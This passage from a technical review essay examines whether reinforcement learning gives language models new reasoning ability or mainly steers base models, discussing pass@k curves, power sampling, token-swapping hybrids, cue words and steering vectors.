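| Part of the wrong trace supplied | Answering immediately | Continuing the trace first |
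| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20% | 21% to 34% | 43% to 68% |
| First 80% | 16% to 25% | 26% to 50% |

A model that had to answer immediately after reading 80% of another model's wrong trace repeated that model's wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time. The content of a trace can therefore mislead a model as well as help it, and a model can often recover by writing more. But a wrong trace can contain a bad approach, a wrong intermediate result or both, so a model that recovers may be changing its approach or redoing a calculation.

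The controls that use random tokens, dots or another question's reasoning refute the simplest version of the view that traces add computation, which is that any tokens would work as long as there were enough of them. They don't refute the claim that traces add serial depth, because such tokens can't carry the model's results back to its first layer. To test whether a trace helps by storing results or by guiding the search, an experiment would have to give a model the right approach without any of the results, or the results without the approach.

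## Whether base models can already reach the answers

If base models reason well and only navigate badly, as Sloan claims, the solution to a hard problem is already among the responses a base model might write. The model should find it given enough attempts, and RL should mainly reduce the number of attempts it needs.

A solver with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt will almost always fail a test that allows only one. Over 256 attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

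| Success rate per attempt | Within 16 attempts | Within 256 attempts | Within 1,024 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 56% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after RL. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response and left worked examples out of the prompt because these might have taught the base models something about reasoning. They ran similar comparisons on programming and visual problems, but mostly started from models that already had some further training.

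The RL models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the models they were trained from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. One RL model that led by nearly 30 points with a single attempt also lost its lead as the number of attempts increased.

Curves cross like this when training makes a model reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model solves every problem on a test 5% of the time, and RL turns it into a model that solves 70% of the problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL model leads by 56% to 5%. The base model overtakes it at 24 attempts and leads by 96% to 70% at 64. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from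 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They also found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could. They concluded that current RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. In support, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to its RL-trained version's responses, but they checked this on only two problems.

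Unlike the RL-trained models, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. The comparison would therefore have shown a similar gain from RL if there had been one.

Newer base models also improve steeply with more attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 10% of 120 AIME problems in one attempt and 62% within 256 attempts.

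### Lucky guesses

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Under pass@k, a correct guess counts as a solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used it to compare the 32B base model of Qwen2.5 with a version trained with RL. An 8B reasoning model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. The RL model scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

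They also explain how a reward for correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody inspects. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β, where α is larger. The usual RL algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If a share c of the attempts are sound, their expected reward exceeds the average by

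(1 − c)(α − β)

With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that average and unsound ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, though, because it describes how training shifts probability among responses the model already samples.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They took the hardest problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%, and read the reasoning behind every correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the RL model. The samples are tiny, but I see no sign in them that the base model relied more on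 luck.

The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program has to pass every test and almost never does so by accident. Guessing therefore inflates the base models' scores in mathematics but can't explain all the crossings. The judge that Wen and colleagues used may also have been too strict with base models, since it had to reject incomplete reasoning, including correct solutions that skipped steps. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team's RL model that kept its lead on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6 through 1,024 attempts, so the curves don't always cross.

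### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests whether a base model can match one trained with RL through better sampling alone. Its method, power sampling, needs neither training nor a way to check answers. It also returns a single response, which avoids the problem of having one correct response in 100 and not knowing which one it is.

A model gives each complete response x a probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary sampling draws x with that probability. Power sampling is designed to draw x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, and Karan and Du mostly set α to 4. With α at 4, a response that is twice as probable as another under ordinary sampling becomes 16 times as probable under power sampling.

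Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but does so one token at a time, regardless of what can follow each token. Suppose a model starts with approach A 40% of the time and approach B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each complete response that uses B has a probability of 20%.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of choosing A |
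| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 0.4⁴ | 0.6⁴ | 16% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 0.4⁴ | 3 × 0.2⁴ | 84% |

Low temperature favours B because B is the more likely first token, while power sampling favours A because A leads to the most likely complete response. Karan and Du think power sampling helps with reasoning because some tokens are likely overall but lead only to continuations that are each unlikely, and a few such tokens can ruin a solution.

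Nobody can draw from the power distribution exactly, since that would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
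3. The software computes A = [p(new) / p(old)]⁴ × q(old) / q(new), where q is the probability of writing that version from the chosen position at a temperature of 1/4. If A is at least 1, it keeps the new version. Otherwise it keeps it with probability A.
4. After ten rewrites the model adds another block, and the process continues until the response is complete.

The factor with q corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others. With enough rewrites, the results approach the power distribution, and ten rewrites give an approximation.

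Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO training on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
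| RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to RL on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming, which the RL training had not covered. But low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. Much of the base model's weakness was therefore random slips that low temperature prevents, and perhaps 6 points came from looking further ahead. On HumanEval, another model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after RL, but RL had lowered its score from 21.3%, so it was a poor comparison.

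Response length matters more for the dispute over traces. On MATH-500, responses averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling, 679 with power sampling and 671 after RL. The rewrites that power sampling rejects pass no intermediate results to the final text, so the method improved the responses a great deal while making their chains of steps only slightly longer. This is good evidence that poorly chosen steps and avoidable mistakes limited these models more than a lack of serial depth did.

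Getting that direction took a lot of computation. With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and a response of T tokens, the method generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For N = 10, B = 192 and T = 679, that is 8.84 times as many, or about 6,000 tokens for one response. The multiplier grows with the length of the response. At 12,000 tokens, about the length of the AIME responses from the 32B model trained on high-entropy tokens, the same settings would generate 156 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, or nearly 1.9 million.

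### Rewriting from the decision points

A random position is usually a poor place to start a rewrite. If a model chooses between two proof strategies at token 10 of a 1,000-token response, a uniformly random cut falls early enough to revisit that choice only about 1% of the time, so most rewrites change details of the strategy already chosen.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) make cuts more likely where entropy has just jumped, meaning that the model has suddenly become less certain of the next token. They prove that, in an idealised setting where these jumps occur exactly at the decisions, the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions, while with random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens.

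To see whether the jumps mark real decisions, they resampled responses to MATH-500 problems from different positions. Among 16 continuations from a large jump, an average of 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from positions with little or no jump. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, perhaps because a continuation from an unimportant position can still pass through important ones later.

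With the new cuts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0% on MATH-500, up from 73.1% with random cuts in the same setup. Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with spending the same number of tokens on separate attempts and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Their method, which chooses where to spend the extra tokens, did better in all six comparisons at the ordinary temperature and in five of six at low temperature. However, none of the five models they tested scored above 13.1% on the 2026 AIME.

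*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sped up power sampling by not rewriting blocks in which the model was nearly certain of every token. These made up more than half the blocks on HumanEval. In the other blocks, the method started rewrites just before uncertain tokens and generated five candidates at a time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it ran up to 12.6 times as fast as standard power sampling, with similar accuracy. Choosing the starting positions at random instead made little difference on MATH-500 but lowered accuracy by up to 5 points on GPQA Diamond.

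### Problems that base models miss

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 responses to each problem from the base model, it solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. This agrees with Sloan's claim, but these problems were not close to the limit of what the base model could do, since its average success rate on them was already 23.5%.

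In another experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues found that short RL training mostly taught the model to present its answer in the form the grader expected. They identified the directions in the model's activations that RL had strengthened and added them to the model from before RL. Its accuracy under strict grading rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%, but its accuracy with formatting ignored changed only modestly. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy with formatting ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%. An early gain in pass@1 can therefore exaggerate how much better a model has become at finding solutions.

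*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that RL training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It starts from a weakness of GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group average, and the problem contributes nothing to training. With eight attempts per problem and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time, so RL learns little from the problems the model most needs to learn.

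Their remedy has three stages, which they repeat three times. First, they sample 256 solutions to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. Next, they train the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability. Finally, they apply ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed in 256 attempts.

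Some of this change can come from retesting alone. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even without training in between. But chance should move problems in both directions, and judging from the figures, only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, so the improvement is probably real.

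It is less clear that RL caused the improvement. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can extend the range of problems a model solves. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One starting model got 15.2% on MATH-500 in a single attempt, yet Wen and colleagues used the same 8B reasoning model to judge mathematical reasoning. If a length limit or a formatting problem lowered its score, the model could already solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

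### Attempts and depth in agents

For a model that uses tools, the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt are easy to vary separately. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define pass@(k, T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. In their experiments, the tool is a search engine over ten paragraphs. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model has to search for the director's name, then use that name in a second search. Allowing more attempts with one search each doesn't make that second search possible, although the model might still guess the answer or remember it from training.

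Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions that each needed two searches. They then tested it on 100 problems of each kind, with 64 attempts per problem. When the search tool was available, the model could search up to five times per attempt.

| Problems | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
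| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model did slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, and its lead was largest with 64 attempts. This reverses the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent new abilities.

Gaining five problems and losing one is too little evidence to support that. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The two models also differed on six mathematics problems, although the training had included no mathematics. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after two, so RL had not taught the agent to search in longer chains. Zhai and colleagues describe the effect as a shift towards strategies the starting model already used. If so, that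 model might solve the five problems with more attempts.

Distinguishing attempts from depth is still useful because more rounds of search, like a longer trace, add steps that depend on earlier ones, and more attempts don't. The pass@k experiments in mathematics vary only the number of attempts.

No finite number of failures can show that a solution is out of reach. If a model fails 64 times, its success rate could still be as high as 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 256 failures it could be as high as 1.2%. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually produce a correct proof by chance, because it gives every token some probability unless unlikely tokens are cut off. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and rest their case on base models succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Whether a model can reach an answer therefore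 has to be judged within a stated number of attempts.

### What the base models' successes leave open

Base models also write out their reasoning. Yue and colleagues examined correct base-model solutions to the hardest AIME problems, picked from 2,048 attempts, and found that the solutions tended to be long and to include the model reconsidering its own steps. The base models' success therefore doesn't show that they could reach the answers without a trace.

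A direct test would sample many immediate answers from the base model, but the model could often succeed by guessing. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, so a model that guessed their final order after a thousand swaps would have an 88% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, without tracking any of the swaps. Researchers would have to check whether the right answer appeared more often than it would by guessing.

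Making many attempts also takes a lot of computation. At 4,000 tokens each, 256 attempts come to about a million tokens, and a base model might need that many to solve a problem that an RL model solves in one attempt. The extra attempts make up for a poorly directed search by making it larger, and power sampling does something similar with less computation. A high pass@k therefore doesn't show that computation is unimportant.

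A low success rate can also come from errors in execution rather than bad navigation. A model that has a 1% chance of choosing the right approach and then never makes a mistake succeeds in 1% of attempts. A model that always chooses the right approach but has to get through 90 steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, also succeeds in about 1% of attempts. Their pass@k curves are nearly identical, although only the first model chooses approaches badly. The large gain from low temperature suggests that execution errors are common. Telling the two cases apart requires examining the particular tokens where a response goes wrong.

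## Whether a few changed tokens can redirect a whole response

Suppose a base model is about to go wrong, another model supplies the next word, and the base model then reaches the right answer. The base model needed help only at that point and could already do the rest. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on a large scale, using a model trained with RL to supply the words.

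### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

They used the base version of Qwen3-4B and a version they had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The test was the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The two models wrote each hybrid response together, one token at a time:

1. Both models read the same text, and the software finds each model's most likely next token.
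2. If the two tokens differ, the software writes the RL model's token.
3. If they are the same, the software samples the next token from the base model.

About 4% of the tokens in the hybrid responses came from the RL model.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
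| The same, with the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid, with the RL model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Every hybrid response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. That word alone produced 35% of the gain from RL, and the later replacements added another 56%. Ending random sampling where the models disagreed accounts for only 1.5 of the 5.2 points that the later replacements added (third row), so most of their benefit came from the RL model's particular choices.

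One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Factoring the equation gives two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs. In one response, the hybrid added these to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". In the text that followed, most of it written by the base model, the hybrid checked whether the families overlapped, found that (0, 0) belonged to both, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while the hybrid solved it in ten.

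Power sampling, which favours responses that are already likely under the base model, did much worse than borrowing tokens. On MATH-500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models, compared with 87% to 107% for the hybrids. On AIME it had no consistent advantage over always choosing the most likely token. Karan and Du reported much better results, but they compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at full randomness. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, which probably prevented some of the slips that power sampling prevents. Power sampling also worked poorly for long responses, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

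The base model's uncertainty was a good indicator of where RL had changed the predictions most. But concentrating power sampling on those positions didn't help either, so the base model needed the right token as well as the right position.

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the RL model 61.4%. The hybrid's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the RL model chosen 92% of the time, solved only 61.5%. The hybrid may have done better because its attempts were more varied. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. The RL model's better choices therefore don't have to bring the narrowing that Yue and colleagues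 found after RL. The comparison favors the hybrid, though, because the hybrid runs both models for every token.

### An exact match that had to happen

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Akgül, Kannan and colleagues tested a similar replacement rule on MATH-500 with four pairs of base and RL models. Changing 1% to 4% of the tokens made the base model exactly as accurate as the RL model in every pair. They conclude that those few tokens account for the RL model's entire advantage.

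The match was guaranteed, however, because the software always chose the most likely token and used the RL model's whenever the two models differed. Where they didn't differ, the base model's token was also the RL model's, so the result is the same text the RL model would have written alone. The experiment does show that the two models' most likely tokens rarely differ, and that when they do, the RL model's is usually the base model's second or third most likely.

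For the AIME hybrids, the software sampled from the base model wherever the two models agreed. The base model usually draws its most likely token at those positions, so the hybrids stay fairly close to what the RL model would write, though they are not exact copies. This makes it less surprising that they recovered 90% of the gain.

Akgül and colleagues also tried using the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy was high. This left some disagreements uncorrected, so it could have failed. It matched the RL model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another and gave substantial gains in the other two. Inserting random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens gave no improvement and often made the responses worse.

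*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, swapped tokens between a base model's responses and an RL model's. Putting a small share of the RL model's tokens into the base model's responses gradually recovered the performance gain from RL, and putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RL model's responses removed it. The second result is weaker evidence for steering, because a few bad tokens can ruin a solution by changing a number as easily as by changing the approach.

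### Longer responses

The hybrid responses to the AIME problems averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the RL model's 6,504. A few changed tokens may therefore improve accuracy by making the model write more, with length as a *mediator* of the effect. In the overlap example, "Wait" led to a check several lines long, which contained the calculation that corrected the answer. The experiment had no length-matched control, so it can't rule out this explanation.

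The best evidence comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026), which looked for short openings, or cues, that make a base model reason well. The researchers took the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to write. They sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems with each opening, then chose the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most often. This method needs no answer key, yet for Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it found a cue that scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 they tested.

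Olmo's cue was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" and a comma.

| Base model and test | No cue | With the cue | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

On MATH-500, two fixed tokens did about as well as RL. On the harder AIME problems, Olmo's cue recovered only about half of RL's gain, closer to the effect of "Alright" on Qwen3-4B. RL also made the cues more likely, raising the probability that Olmo would begin with its cue from 14% to 65%.

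The cue increased the average length of Olmo's responses on MATH-500 from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Wang and colleagues looked at other openings to see whether the added length explained the gain. Some of the 20 candidates led to responses twice as long as those with the cue, but scored below the base model with no cue. Ten random openings also made responses longer, but scored between 27% and 47%, far below the cue.

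These averages are misleading, because many responses rambled on until they reached the limit of 31,744 tokens. If c is the share of responses that reached the limit, the average length of the others is

(overall average − c × 31,744) / (1 − c)

Without a cue, 12% of responses reached the length limit, and the others averaged about 1,100 tokens. With the cue, 16% reached it, and the others averaged about 1,900. Responses after the random opening that produced the most text averaged 11,540 tokens, but 34% of them reached the limit and the rest again averaged about 1,100. Most of the extra length after random openings therefore came from responses that kept going until they reached the limit. This is good evidence that length alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the cue would work without the extra 800 tokens in a typical finished response.

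Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which one model wrote the opening of a response and another continued it. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line. The last column uses the formula above.

| Opening | Continuation | Accuracy | Average length | Finished responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% | 4,625 | about 900 |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% | 8,380 | about 2,900 |
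| RL model | Base model | 77.7% | 6,831 | about 2,100 |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% | 9,408 | about 4,200 |

When the RL model continued the base model's opening, it wrote much more than the base model would have, but accuracy rose by only two points. When the base model continued the RL model's opening, it wrote less than the RL model had and scored 34 points higher. Length can't explain this difference. One reason for the low score in the second row may be that the base model's opening sometimes already contains a final answer, so the RL model starts too late to help.

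Wang and colleagues also cut responses off after a set number of tokens, and counted them as correct only if the right answer had already appeared. With the cue, Olmo was more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and reached the RL model's accuracy at about half the limit. But responses under the same limit can still differ in length, and one that stops after five tokens has done very little computation, however high the limit is.

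Some responses without the cue are that short. In one problem, 834 students are two-thirds of a school, and the task is to find the total. When Olmo's response began with "Answer", the model gave 1,002 and stopped after five tokens. With the cue, it worked through the fractions in 335 tokens and got the correct answer, 1,251. The cue steered the model towards text that contains working, and the working supplied intermediate results that the short answer lacked.

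So direction does seem to work at least partly by leading the model to do more computation. But the direction still matters, because adding computation without it worked badly. Without the cue, it took the most common answer from nine responses, using 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with it. Wang and Reid also compared long and short traces with the same plan and found that extra length helped little once a trace contained the necessary steps.

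### Why "Okay" works

Sloan compared "but wait" to a signpost to a kind of document. The cue study tested this idea by changing the documents. In Olmo's mid-training data, a more specialised collection used late in its initial training, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this collection and repeated that stage of training.

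Trained on the original data, Olmo scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its response had to begin with "Chicken", and in one case it generated a new problem about chicken nuggets. Trained on the changed data, it scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay", and it still used "chicken" for the bird in ordinary sentences. The opening word therefore works because it appeared before worked reasoning in training, not because the word itself contributes to the mathematics.

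"Okay" kept working after the replacement, probably because the model had learned the association at an earlier stage. To break that association, the researchers also put "Okay" in front of ordinary questions in the training data. When cued with "Okay", the model then wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

A similar change made an unrelated phrase improve accuracy. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the model's accuracy when told to "think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The changed model scored 15% when told to "think step by step".

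The cue also has to come early. The model scored about 70% on MATH-500 with "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph. It scored 23% to 30% with the word at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, below its 38% without the word. By then the model is usually already writing in one style, and a single word doesn't change that style for long.

These results support the version of the steering view in which the trace determines what kind of document the model writes, but they don't hold for every model. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions, added only two or three points. The cue made no difference to a version of Olmo already trained to reason. The effect may be unusually strong in Olmo because its training data contained many synthetic traces with the same opening.

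### Whether the borrowed tokens contain the solution

Borrowing 4% of the tokens in a 6,217-token response means taking about 250 tokens from the RL model. If each one settled an even choice between two options, together they would carry about 250 bits, roughly 25 times the just under ten bits needed to specify one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers. The borrowed tokens could therefore contain parts of the solution as well as directions for finding it.

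Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text.

| Type of replacement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary content words, mostly paraphrases | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Openings and pauses, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
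| Other | 4.4% |

Many of these changes, such as "maybe" instead of "perhaps", probably made no difference. Changes to numbers are a bigger problem for the steering view. There are about five per response, and one can be enough to rescue a solution. In a geometry problem, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, and the RL model's token made it 6, which put a corner of the figure in the right place. A correction like that supplies a result, which makes the model more likely to carry out an approach correctly but doesn't affect which approach it chooses.

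The opening word, "Alright", is the same for every question, so it can't contain any part of a particular solution. The doubt applies to the later replacements, which produced more than half of the gain. Researchers could test these by borrowing only the pauses or only the numbers and measuring which improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest keeping only the words that signal reconsideration, at the positions where the RL model would use them.

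### Steering without supplying the words

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues built a different kind of hybrid, in which the base model writes every token but steering vectors change its internal activations. A *steering vector* is a direction added to those activations to produce a particular behaviour, such as checking a result. The study's 2026 version covers nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

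The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 groups, based on the model's activations while it wrote them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Another language model then named the behaviour in each group.

Next they ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the positions where the two models predicted different tokens. They labelled each position with the most active group. For each group, they trained a steering vector, along with a small network that controls its strength, to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token.

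When the hybrid answers a new question, both models read the text so far. If they predict the same token, the software writes it. If they disagree, the software uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a behaviour and adds the matching vector to the base model. The table gives some results on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
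| 1.5B, trained with RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 32B, trained with RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained with RL, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. The reported average recovery for distilled models is 11%, but this seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained with both RL and distillation. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The two smallest RL models also raise the 76% average considerably. For the 7B and 32B models trained with RL, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests.

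Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find good vectors.

Tests of the method's parts used two of the RL-trained models, on which the full method recovered about 77% of the gap.

| Change to the method | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B |
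| --- | --- |
| A random behaviour at each position | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

A negative figure means that the hybrid did worse than the base model. Improvement therefore requires the right vectors, not just any disturbance of the activations. Using them at the right time also matters, especially for the smaller model.

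The study is better evidence for steering than the experiments that replace tokens, because it uses the same vectors for every problem. A vector that makes the model check its work can't supply the fact that a length is 6, as a borrowed token can. The researchers argue instead that a few vectors applied now and then can't contain enough information to spell out the answers. The arithmetic doesn't quite support that, since 50 choices among 15 vectors could convey almost 200 bits.

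The base model still depends on the reasoning model for steering: the reasoning model runs alongside it throughout, and its activations determine when to intervene and which behaviour to use. The study is evidence that the base model can do much of the reasoning when something else triggers each behaviour at the right time, which is close to Sloan's description of a fine thinker that navigates badly. The study doesn't settle the question about length, because all the models had the same 2,048-token limit but their responses could still differ in length.

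Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at backtracking, where a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another. They used GPT-4o to mark where a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from R1 backtracked in its traces. They then ran the same traces through the base Llama-3.1-8B, averaged its activations over a short stretch starting about 13 tokens before each marked place, and subtracted its average activation over the traces in general.

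Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model, where it came from, did not. The direction also didn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it probably represents something more general that the distilled model had learned to respond to by backtracking.

This agrees with the other study's results for the same two models, where steering the base model recovered essentially none of the gap. The base model seems to represent something useful for backtracking but doesn't use it to backtrack. The evidence comes from only one pair of models and is based on word counts instead of accuracy. The direction was also often active when the model didn't backtrack, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

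### Adding "Wait"

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made models reason for longer by appending "Wait" to their traces, a method called budget forcing. Adding the word seemed like a simple way to improve a model's performance. But other work that year found that suppressing such words shortened responses without lowering accuracy, and that more reflection didn't always help, according to Zhang and colleagues.

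The hybrid experiment raises the question again because the RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this pattern in the base model with fixed rules. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the model began a new section right after a formula, where the RL model often paused. Another inserted "Re", the start of words like "re-examine", in similar places.

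| Rule | Solved in one attempt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% |
| Insert "Wait" after a formula | 4.5% |
| Insert "Re" in similar places | 4.3% |
| Insert both | 2.3% |
| Insert "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.3% |
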